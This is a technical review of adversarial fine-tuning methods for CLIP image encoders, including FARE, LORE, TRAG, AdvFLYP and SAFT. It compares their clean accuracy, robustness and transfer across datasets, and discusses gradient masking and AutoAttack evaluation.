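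### Fixed weights

The weights in the loss usually set the balance. A larger weight on the label term fits the model more closely to the training classes, which can make CLIP worse on other classes. A larger weight on agreement with a non-robust reference's clean outputs protects clean accuracy, but at the extreme the model stays as vulnerable to attack as the reference. A larger self-consistency weight makes outputs change less under attack, but past some point it also flattens the clean outputs. How sharply this happens depends on the target. Doubling β lowered TRADES-U's clean accuracy by 12 points but hardly affected TgRA.

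A weight determines how much one loss counts relative to the other. It doesn't fix the model's accuracy, so the same weight can produce different results on another dataset or with another distance measure. Finding the Pareto front between clean accuracy and robustness takes a separate training run for each weight.

The right exchange rate may also change during training. Let *g*<sub>c</sub> be the gradient of the clean loss and *g*<sub>a</sub> the gradient of the loss under attack. A small training step of size *s* that uses *g*<sub>c</sub> + β*g*<sub>a</sub> changes the clean loss by about

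$$-s\left(\|g_c\|^2 + \beta\, g_c\cdot g_a\right)$$

If the gradients of the two losses are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative, so a large enough β makes the clean loss rise. For gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.3, the clean loss rises once β exceeds about 3.3. A step with β = 1 would lower both losses.

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) reports such conflicts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It measures conflict by combining the lengths of the two gradients with 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The conflict grows with the attack budget, which suggests that a weight chosen for a budget of 1/255 may be a poor choice at 8/255.

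One approach is to choose a new combination of gradients at each step. *ExGrad* (2026) computes three gradients at the same weights, estimates how each would affect the model's classification margins, and combines them into a single update without changing the loss. Most of this work concerns classifiers trained with labels, so it's unclear how often a reference term and a robustness term conflict in CLIP.

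### A limit on clean drift

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, replace the fixed weight with a limit on how far fine-tuning may move the embedding of a clean image. LORE (Lagrangian-optimized robust embeddings) minimises the same attacked distance as FARE, but adds a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\|f(x')-f_0(x)\|_2^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

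The constraint applies to almost every image *x*. At ρ = 0.1, a common setting in the experiments, a clean embedding may move by up to 32% of its original length.

Ordinary gradient descent can't enforce a limit like this, so LORE turns it into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier λ:

$$\max_\omega \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\|f(x')-f_0(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_\omega(x)\big(\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2 - \rho\|f_0(x)\|_2^2\big)\Big]$$

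A small two-layer network with weights ω calculates λ for each image from the frozen encoder's embedding. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. PGD finds an attacked version of each image in the batch.
2. The encoder takes five training steps that lower the loss, while the multiplier network stays fixed.
3. The multiplier network takes one step that raises the loss. This pushes λ up for images beyond the limit and down for images within it.

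The limit on drift also limits how much an image's similarity to any text can change:

$$|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))| \le 2\sqrt{\rho}$$

This follows from the similarity bound that Schlarmann's group proved for FARE, with the drift set to its largest permitted value, √ρ‖*f*₀(*x*)‖. The guarantee is weak at practical settings. At ρ = 0.1, it allows similarity to change by 0.63, while in the original CLIP the best-matching class text scores only about 0.075 higher than the average text. Guaranteeing a change of no more than 0.01 would require ρ = 0.000025.

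To compare LORE with a fixed weight, Khodabandeh and colleagues added λ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*₀(*x*)‖² to FARE's loss and varied λ. They also trained ten LORE models with different values of ρ. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, LORE had the better Pareto front. Giving each image its own multiplier seems to be part of the reason, because a version of LORE with one adjustable multiplier for all images had similar clean accuracy but was clearly less robust.

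LORE was also compared with plain FARE on 13 zero-shot datasets after training on ImageNet. The attacks were two strong versions of PGD from AutoAttack. The original CLIP had 64.0% clean accuracy.

| Training budget | Test budget | FARE clean | LORE clean | FARE robust | LORE robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| 2/255 | 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
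| 4/255 | 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| 8/255 | 4/255 | 31.0% | 41.2% | 18.0% | 24.2% |

LORE's advantage in clean accuracy grows with the training budget. This fits the training curves, where FARE's clean accuracy falls sharply at the start when the budget is large. LORE's multipliers are higher in this phase and keep the encoder closer to the original.

PCAM, a medical dataset with only two classes, contributes 3.7 of the 22.5 points in LORE's average robust accuracy at 4/255. LORE's accuracy on PCAM was 50.0% on clean images and 48.4% under attack, about what a model would get by giving almost every image the same answer. FARE benefits in the same way, so PCAM inflates both averages more than it changes the difference between them.

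The number of training steps is a more serious concern. Both methods made the same number of passes through the data, but LORE updates its encoder five times per batch. In experiments by Khodabandeh's group, moving from one update to three or five improved LORE's clean and robust accuracy. If FARE made the usual single update, some of LORE's lead may come from its extra updates.

The gap was much wider on another CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, trained at 8/255 and tested on ImageNet-100. Clean accuracy was 26.5% with FARE and 70.5% with LORE, and accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.3% with FARE and 17.8% with LORE. LORE also raised clean accuracy on the small version of DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without texts or labels. With training at 8/255 and testing on ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 55.1% to 75.1%, and accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 8.1% to 13.7%. With training at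 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 69.2% to 77.3%, but accuracy under attack at 4/255 fell slightly, from 30.7% to 30.3%.

LORE's theory leaves several gaps. Adjusting a multiplier doesn't always find the best model within a limit. Suppose that only three models are possible:

| Model | Clean drift | Attacked distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 1 |

If the limit on drift is 5, B is the best choice, but no value of λ makes B minimize attacked distance plus λ times drift. Model A minimizes that sum when λ is above 1.125 and C does when λ is below it, so training could swing between a model that stays closer to the reference than the limit requires and one that exceeds the limit. The resulting shortfall, called a duality gap, disappears when the set of possible models is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members, but neural networks don't form such a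 set.

Khodabandeh et al. derive a bound on the gap. The bound grows with the attack budget, the square root of the number of pixel values and the encoder's sensitivity to its input, so it may be large. The proof also wrongly sets all the multipliers to zero at the optimum, which would mean that the limit had no effect there. Without that step, the bound needs an additional term, proportional to the average multiplier.

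The multiplier network is a further approximation. If it is too simple to treat images individually, it enforces the limit only on average. The alternating updates are also not proven to converge. The limit covers only images like those in training. The user still has to choose ρ, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.2 across the experiments, but ρ is easier to interpret than a loss weight.

### The training budget

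Another way to avoid early damage is to begin with a weaker attack. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tested this on ordinary adversarial training, with labels and no reference term. They added a new classification layer to each of six non-robust pretrained networks, including two CLIP image encoders, and fine-tuned each network for 50 epochs on one of five datasets.

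Training against full-strength attacks from the first step often prevented the networks from learning the task at all. Ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy almost immediately, but with attacks at 4/255, a Swin network took about 10 epochs to begin learning the varied objects in Caltech-256, about 25 for car models, and more than 30 for aircraft variants. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%.

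This is probably because the pretrained features are useful but fragile. The new classification layer starts with random weights, and attacks distort the features before that layer has learned to use them. The loss curves also show that ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss but raised the loss under attack, which suggests that the gradients of the two losses conflict.

Epsilon scheduling, the remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose, changes the budget from epoch to epoch. With ε<sub>goal</sub> as the final budget, it is

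$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_{\text{goal}} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[6pt] \varepsilon_{\text{goal}} & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

With *T*₁ = 12 and *T*₂ = 37, training uses no attacks until epoch 12, then increases the attack budget linearly until epoch 37 and keeps it at its final value for the remaining epochs. For a final budget of 4/255, the budget at epoch 20 is 1.28/255.

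Averaged over the six networks, the results at 4/255 were:

| Dataset | Fixed budget, clean | Fixed budget, robust | Schedule, clean | Schedule, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft variants | 6.4% | 3.5% | 69.2% | 29.8% |
| Car models | 25.7% | 14.2% | 82.4% | 45.3% |
| Dog breeds | 46.0% | 18.8% | 70.8% | 21.5% |
| Bird species | 47.2% | 23.6% | 77.4% | 34.6% |
| Caltech-256 | 65.4% | 43.0% | 81.0% | 48.9% |

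These figures come from a 10-step attack. For Swin on cars and aircraft, the schedule's robust accuracy was only about a point lower under AutoAttack.

The averages hide some losses. In 9 of the 30 combinations of network and dataset, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy at 4/255. To compare such cases, Ngnawé's group introduced "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

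$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_{\text{goal}}]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{goal}}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{goal}}} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon\, d\varepsilon$$

On Caltech-256, for instance, the schedule raised Swin's clean accuracy from 80.0% to 85.4% and lowered its accuracy at 4/255 from 57.2% to 56.4%. Expected robustness rose from 69.2% to 72.0%. The schedule improved expected robustness in all 30 combinations, at both 4/255 and 8/255. This measure suits a system that receives a mixture of clean and altered images, but it is less informative about a determined attacker, who has no reason to use less than the maximum allowed perturbation.

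The timing of the schedule is itself a control over the balance. These results are for Swin on car models at 4/255:

| Attacks begin (*T*₁) | Full strength (*T*₂) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Epoch 0 | Epoch 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| Epoch 5 | Epoch 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% |
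| Epoch 12 | Epoch 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Epoch 12 | Epoch 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |

Increasing the attack strength gradually matters more than starting without an attack. Jumping from no attack to full strength at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned, while a slow increase from the beginning worked fairly well. Reaching full strength later preserved clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

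Scheduling helps less when the starting network is already robust. A robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned on aircraft gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy from the schedule but lost 12.3 points of accuracy under attack. Methods with a frozen reference usually fall between these cases. Their starting model is fragile, but it can already do the task, so it doesn't have to learn a new classification layer under attack. FARE's early drop at large budgets suggests that a schedule might still help. A simple test would compare a schedule with LORE, which addresses the same drop by raising the penalty on drift.

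### Weighting by example

A single weight or budget treats all images alike. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, instead give more weight to images on which an attack leaves the model unsure of the correct class. Their loss for CLIP is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y,p(x')) + \alpha\,\big(1-p_y(x')\big)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x)\big) + \beta\,\|f(x')-f_0(x')\|_2$$

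with α = 2 and β = 1. If the fine-tuned model gives the correct class 90% on an attacked image, the weight on the KL term is 0.1. If it gives the correct class 20%, the weight is 0.8. The frozen reference receives the clean image in the KL term and the attacked image in the feature term.

The KL term deliberately puts the fine-tuned model's output first, which heavily penalizes a high probability for a class to which the reference gives a low one. For example, if the reference gives two classes 99% and 1%, and the fine-tuned model gives each 50% under attack, the divergence is 1.61 in this order and 0.64 in the reverse order.

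Naghavian and Tavassolipour report that their method, trained on TinyImageNet at 1/255, has higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR, which aligns CLIP's attention maps on clean and attacked images. With 100-step PGD, their method also beat PMG-AFT in both clean and robust accuracy, and it needed less memory. PMG-AFT has no feature term and gives its reference model only attacked images, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weights.

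Hard images may not always deserve more emphasis. Lee and Chung found that a student overfits when given confident targets on images it can't learn robustly, and such images would tend to receive high weights here.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that images near the decision boundary contribute little to robustness. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attacks of size 8/255 and identified the correctly classified images that an attack of 0.8/255 could flip. Weakening the training attack on these images to 0.8/255, or removing it, barely changed the model's robustness, and the 0.8/255 attack also improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the model much less robust.

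The full method, RAAT (robust alignment adversarial training), combines the weaker attack with a term that encourages predictions to change smoothly between two altered versions of an image. Compared with plain adversarial training of ResNet-18, it raised CIFAR-10 clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.6% to 58.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.0% to 25.7%. The gains are small, and the weaker attack is only part of the method.

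RAAT weakens the attack on images that a tiny change can flip to another class, while confidence-aware weighting gives those images more weight. Their results don't directly contradict each other, because RAAT trains a small classifier from scratch without a reference, whereas the confidence weights multiply a loss term that pulls the model towards the frozen CLIP's prediction on the clean image. Earlier CIFAR-100 results that Wang, Ye and colleagues collected don't settle which approach is better either. GAIRAT and MAIL, which emphasise images near the decision boundary, reached 17.5% and 22.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, both below plain adversarial training, but MMA, which weakens the attack on such images, reached only 18.4%.

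## Do the gains hold on clean data and on other datasets?

Robustness carries over to datasets outside the training data, but clean accuracy on them falls. When training perturbations are limited to 1/255, the best methods lose about two to four points on average. At 2/255 they lose six or more, and clean accuracy drops by 20 points on a few datasets. The claim of robustness "without losing clean accuracy" therefore holds only on particular datasets, mostly ones that resemble the training images.

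### Losses by dataset

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* has the broadest comparison. All its models start from ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP's image encoder that splits a picture into 32-by-32-pixel patches. Each model was trained on ImageNet with an attack budget of 2/255 and tested with the same budget on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The last column is the average without ImageNet.

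| Model | Clean, 16 datasets | Robust, 16 datasets | Clean, 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.60% | 0.35% | 65.85% |
| TeCoA | 49.20% | 26.33% | 48.77% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.08% | 31.99% | 53.61% |
| FARE | 57.09% | 29.34% | 57.10% |
| AGFT | 56.35% | 33.60% | 56.12% |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% | 58.83% |

All four methods that use a reference model beat TeCoA on both measures, but they remain well below the original CLIP on clean images. Including the training set increases TRAG's lead over FARE on clean images from 1.7 points to 2.5.

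The averages combine very different results:

| Dataset | Original, clean | FARE, clean | TRAG, clean | TRAG, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (training set) | 61.89% | 56.87% | 71.16% | 41.48% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 40.75% | 35.61% | 41.37% | 22.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.56% | 57.50% | 62.32% | 33.69% |
| STL-10 (ten everyday classes) | 97.28% | 93.77% | 95.69% | 80.99% |
| Oxford Pets | 87.33% | 83.19% | 84.20% | 58.86% |
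| Stanford Cars | 58.62% | 48.71% | 45.29% | 11.40% |
| Flowers102 | 66.15% | 52.23% | 49.93% | 19.01% |
| Food101 | 83.51% | 64.72% | 62.78% | 19.87% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 43.72% | 17.59% | 22.80% | 11.24% |

TRAG gains nine points on ImageNet and loses almost nothing on CIFAR-100 or the drawings. Cars, flowers, food and satellite images account for two-thirds of its loss across the 15 other datasets. ImageNet's labels distinguish few car models, flowers or dishes, so training on them does little to preserve the encoder's ability to tell such classes apart. FARE, which ignores the labels, keeps more accuracy than TRAG on cars, flowers and food, though it still loses 10 to 19 points. Training with labels doesn't guarantee a gain even on ImageNet, since TeCoA also uses them and its clean accuracy there fell to 55.66%.

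Robustness follows a similar pattern. TRAG's accuracy under attack is 85% of its clean accuracy on STL-10 but only 25% of it on Stanford Cars. Car models look much alike, so a smaller change in the embedding is probably enough for one to be misclassified as another. On EuroSAT, accuracy under attack is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

### Training budget and model size

A larger training budget costs more clean accuracy with every method. These are the points lost relative to the original CLIP, averaged over the same 16 datasets:

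| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 9.3 | 16.4 | 22.7 | 28.2 |
| FARE | 3.7 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 17.9 |
| AGFT | 4.7 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 16.6 |
| TRAG | 1.9 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

Of these methods, TRAG comes closest to keeping clean accuracy, losing 1.9 points at 1/255. That figure includes ImageNet, though, and if TRAG gained as much there as it did at 2/255, it lost about 2.7 points on the other datasets.

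Khodabandeh and colleagues also tested LORE at larger budgets. After training at 10/255, clean accuracy averaged over the 13 zero-shot datasets was 28.0% for FARE and 41.2% for LORE, compared with 64.0% for the original CLIP. LORE still classified 74.3% of the everyday objects in Caltech-101 correctly, down from 84.1%, but its accuracy on flowers fell from 66.3% to 22.0%. Even at the smallest budget, LORE lowered accuracy on EuroSAT from 46.1% to 29.9%, though accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, from 63.3% to 64.5%.

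The effect of model size is harder to measure. TRAG reached 70.8% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy with the larger ViT-L/14, compared with 59.6% and 35.1% with ViT-B/32. But ViT-L/14 was more accurate to begin with, so its higher final scores don't imply that it lost less accuracy during fine-tuning. TRAG's lead over TeCoA on clean images narrowed from 10.4 points with ViT-B/32 to 6.7 with ViT-L/14, which is consistent with larger encoders losing less accuracy when the fine-tuning method is worse.

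DINOv2, the encoder trained without text, allows a more direct comparison of encoder sizes. Raising FARE's perturbation budget in training from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered clean ImageNet accuracy by 14.1 points for the small version and 8.9 for the base version. With LORE, the same increase lowered it by 2.2 points for the small version and raised it by 0.3 for the base version. Larger encoders seem to lose less clean accuracy when trained against stronger attacks, although these tests used the training dataset, where accuracy losses tend to be smallest.

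### Is ImageNet the cause?

Xing and colleagues blame fine-tuning CLIP on one labelled dataset. TeCoA and its successors train on a narrower collection of images than CLIP did, and they train the model to match every image of a class to the same sentence, whatever else the image contains. Their own method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial images in much the same way as CLIP was originally trained.

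CLIP's own training data isn't public, so Xing's group drew a million image-text pairs at random from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and their accompanying texts. Each batch has *N* = 256 pairs. For attacked image *i*, let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the softmax probability of its own text among all the texts in the batch. For text *i*, let *b<sub>i</sub>* be the probability of its own image among all the attacked images. The loss is CLIP's original one, computed on attacked images:

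$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{-\log a_i - \log b_i}{2}$$

PGD raises this loss by changing all 256 images together, because each image also affects the terms for the other pairs. Training then updates the image encoder to lower the loss. The text encoder stays frozen, since unfreezing it lowered clean accuracy by about two points and robust accuracy by about four.

Without any reference term, AdvFLYP averaged 54.3% clean accuracy on 14 datasets, compared with 51.4% for TeCoA trained on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, AdvFLYP's accuracy was 34.9% and TeCoA's was 32.2%. The clean gains were largest where ImageNet's labels help least, with 11 points on cars and nine on food. AdvFLYP was two points worse on pets, probably because ImageNet has so many dog breeds.

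But the original CLIP averaged 62.0% clean accuracy on these datasets, so AdvFLYP still lost almost eight points, or six with its reference and self-consistency penalties. FARE trained on ImageNet and lost only 2.6 points, though it was much less robust, at 21.0% under AutoAttack. Since FARE lost so little, training on ImageNet's images can't be the main reason clean accuracy falls.

An experiment without attacks gives a rough idea of how much the data matter. Xing's group fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean web pairs and, separately, on 100,000 clean ImageNet pictures:

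| Model | ImageNet | Food101 | Stanford Cars | Average of 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.75% | 83.83% | 52.13% | 62.03% |
| Fine-tuned on web pairs | 59.69% | 83.06% | 52.94% | 62.14% |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 67.19% | 77.99% | 46.61% | 60.46% |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet without attacks caused forgetting on the same kinds of classes where TRAG loses most, but the average loss was only 1.6 points, compared with 10.7 for TeCoA. Fine-tuning on web pairs caused no average loss without attacks, but AdvFLYP, which adds them, lost 7.8 points. The runs differ in length and amount of data, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that most of the lost accuracy comes from adversarial training itself and that better data would recover only a few points.

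AdvFLYP changes the loss, the texts and the images at once. To separate their effects, Xing and colleagues first used the contrastive loss on ImageNet with ordinary class sentences. Clean accuracy was 51.7% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.2%, about the same as TeCoA, so changing the loss alone made little difference. They then had a vision-language model describe every ImageNet picture and trained on the pictures and descriptions with AdvFLYP's penalties. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 36.9%, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT and 37.7% for the full AdvFLYP on web pairs. Most of the improvement therefore came from the descriptions, perhaps with some help from the extra penalties. The web pictures added less than a point on average, though they raised accuracy by more than five points on cars and scenes and lowered it by five on pets.

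Experiments in the TRAG paper also suggest that training on web data doesn't solve the problem. The experiments used ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP with smaller patches. Training on CC3M, a cleaned collection of web images and captions, instead of ImageNet lowered average clean accuracy across 16 test datasets from 60.3% to 59.4% for FARE and from 63.0% to 61.8% for TRAG. Robust accuracy fell by 2.6 and 4.0 points, respectively. The test datasets include ImageNet, which favours the models trained on it, but large enough gains on the other 15 would still have raised the average.

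Training on captions made CLIP better at finding the image that matches a caption, but worse at finding the caption that matches an image. The tests used Flickr30k and COCO, two sets of captioned photographs outside the training data. After TRAG training on CC3M, CLIP ranked the right image first for 65.8% of captions in Flickr30k, up from 62.1% for the original model, and for 35.8% in COCO, up from 33.3%. On the reverse task, it lost 1.5 points on Flickr30k and 4.0 on COCO. CoCa and SigLIP, two other image-text models, lost between two and four and a half points on both retrieval tasks.

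### Richer descriptions of each class

If the texts matter more than the pictures, a labelled dataset with better class descriptions might be enough. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked pictures of six kinds of animal to make them less similar to sentences like "A photo of a dog". The attack always reduced that similarity, but it reduced similarity to detailed descriptions of each animal for only 64.8% of the pictures. An encoder that trains on such attacks may learn to resist changes tied to one particular sentence.

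Their method, SAFT, works as follows:

1. A language model describes what each class looks like.
2. CLIP's text encoder compares every description with the class name, and SAFT keeps the five most similar. This removes many irrelevant or invented descriptions.
3. PGD changes the image to lower its average similarity to those five texts.
4. Training updates the image encoder to raise that average again.

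In practice, SAFT builds on the loss of TGA-ZSR, the method based on attention maps. SAFT-L takes its descriptions from a language model alone, while SAFT-M uses a model that also receives five example pictures per class. After training on TinyImageNet, the averages on 15 other datasets were as follows, with 100-step PGD at 1/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.72% | 6.62% |
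| TeCoA | 43.08% | 26.00% |
| FARE | 58.68% | 17.88% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58% | 31.50% |
| SAFT-L | 55.27% | 35.35% |
| SAFT-M | 56.01% | 33.78% |

Both versions of SAFT beat the model that Zhang and colleagues label "CLIP" on clean images as well as under attack, but that model, shown in the first row, had already lost accuracy through ordinary fine-tuning on TinyImageNet. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SAFT breaks the usual pattern. On Food101, the untouched CLIP classifies about 84% of images correctly, compared with 47.1% for the fine-tuned model and 58.7% for SAFT-L. SAFT-L lost less accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it still lost about 25 points. On a similar collection of datasets, Wang and colleagues measured 60.0% for the untouched CLIP, about four points above SAFT-M.

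TGA-ZSR is the fairer comparison because SAFT uses the same underlying loss. The descriptions added 3.9 points of robust accuracy and 0.7 points of clean accuracy. Without step 2, SAFT-L had 33.6% robust accuracy and 54.5% clean accuracy, no better than TGA-ZSR on clean images.

A larger and more varied training set also seems to help. After one pass through ImageNet, SAFT-M averaged 63.7% clean accuracy on 15 other datasets, 8.7 points more than PMG-AFT, although PMG-AFT was more robust. Those 15 presumably include TinyImageNet in place of ImageNet. All of TinyImageNet's classes also occur in ImageNet, so the average may overstate accuracy on unfamiliar classes.

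With the larger ViT-L/14, SAFT-L had 63.1% clean accuracy, 1.2 points more than FARE. Its published average accuracy under attack, 53.5%, is unreliable because the listed scores average 55.7%, and on three datasets the score under attack equals the clean score to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. On the other 12 datasets, SAFT-L averages 49.0% under attack and FARE 37.9%, so SAFT-L's advantage is probably real.

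### New pictures of familiar classes

A new dataset usually differs from the training set in both its classes and its style of image. To examine the change in style more closely, Xing and colleagues tested PMG-AFT, trained on ImageNet, on four datasets that share many or all of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in odd positions, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds. The researchers measured robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at 1/255.

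| Dataset | Original, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | AdvFLYP, clean | PMG-AFT, robust | AdvFLYP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 61.74% | 52.43% | 39.42% | 31.15% |
| ImageNet-R | 65.10% | 59.94% | 60.40% | 40.95% | 42.45% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.47% | 36.91% | 37.07% | 25.07% | 25.36% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.71% | 12.32% | 13.32% | 3.01% | 4.04% |
| ObjectNet | 33.28% | 21.47% | 22.36% | 9.61% | 10.72% |

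PMG-AFT is more accurate than the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images but less accurate on all four variants. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy falls by more than half. Its robustness also transfers unevenly. Accuracy under attack is about two-thirds of clean accuracy on ImageNet, renditions and drawings, but 45% on ObjectNet and 24% on ImageNet-A.

Xing's group take the gain on ImageNet as a sign that PMG-AFT has partly memorised that dataset. That may well explain the gain, but not the losses elsewhere. AdvFLYP trained on web pairs instead, and its four variants still lost 8.6 points on average, compared with 9.2 for PMG-AFT. Something common to both methods must therefore cause most of the loss. Perhaps adversarial training discourages an encoder from using fine detail, which drawings mostly lack but difficult photographs may require. None of these experiments tested this directly.

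Resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to ordinary image damage. Khodabandeh and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-C, which adds common corruptions such as noise, blur and compression to ImageNet pictures. FARE trained at 2/255 lost a substantial amount of accuracy on corrupted pictures, while LORE lost much less and even beat the original CLIP on some corruptions, including JPEG compression. Larger training budgets made both methods less accurate on both corrupted and clean pictures.

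LORE trained at 4/255 also stayed more accurate than FARE under random pixel noise. The gap was fairly steady up to a standard deviation of about 40 on the 0–255 scale, then closed as both models failed increasingly often. LORE already leads FARE by 7.5 points on clean ImageNet images at this budget, so much of its advantage under noise may come from the clean accuracy it kept.

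## Does the robustness survive stronger attacks?

The robustness mostly survives stronger attacks, as long as they stay within the budget used in training. In most tests on CLIP at 1/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers a fine-tuned model's accuracy by only about two percentage points. There are two large exceptions, and neither has a settled explanation. Robustness doesn't extend far beyond the training budget. Models trained at 1/255 keep about 4% accuracy or less at 4/255.

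### Gradient masking

Chen and Lee's high-temperature networks probably suffer from gradient masking, which makes PGD fail even though a damaging change exists within the budget. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction for its next step. But raising a pixel from 23 to 24 moves its rounded value from 16 to 32, so the defence makes a one-unit change sixteen times larger.

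In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks tailored to the defences broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. If a defence includes a rounding step, for example, an attacker can compute the gradient as if that step left its input unchanged. If a defence alters the image at random, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

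Large logits can unintentionally cause gradient masking, as in defensive distillation. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct, that class gets a probability of 87%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to its logit is −0.13. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no prediction, but it makes the wrong classes' probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD's steps leave the input unchanged.

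### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack's four attacks fail in different circumstances:

- APGD-CE raises the cross-entropy, as ordinary PGD does, but it starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best image so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR pushes the image towards several wrong classes in turn, with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
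- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps a change if it brings the network closer to a mistake.

In its simpler, untargeted form, the DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where *z<sub>y</sub>* is the correct class's logit and *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying them all by 100 leaves it at −0.5.

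In AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, so a model's score can't be higher than its accuracy under any one of them. But the attacks are fixed, and a defence with unusual parts may still need a tailored one. Methods with a frozen reference are fairly easy to test because the reference isn't used after training, so the model under attack is an ordinary CLIP with different weights.

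### PGD and AutoAttack side by side

Three groups ran both attacks on CLIP at 1/255. Wang and colleagues tested their own method, PMG-AFT, on 16 datasets. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) introduced TGA-ZSR in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* and tested it on the same 16 datasets. Xing and colleagues used 14 datasets. Yu and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps, while the other two groups ran it for ten.

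| Tested by | Model | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Original CLIP | 17.38% | 1.74% |
| | TeCoA | 26.96% | 10.33% |
| | PMG-AFT | 31.95% | 17.91% |
| Yu and colleagues | Original CLIP | 4.90% | 0.09% |
| | TeCoA | 28.06% | 26.55% |
| | PMG-AFT | 32.51% | 30.78% |
| | TGA-ZSR | 42.09% | 30.86% (different loss weights) |
| Xing and colleagues | Original CLIP | 3.06% | 0.05% |
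| | TeCoA | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| | PMG-AFT | 35.85% | 33.89% |
| | TGA-ZSR | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| | AdvFLYP with penalties | 39.15% | 37.74% |

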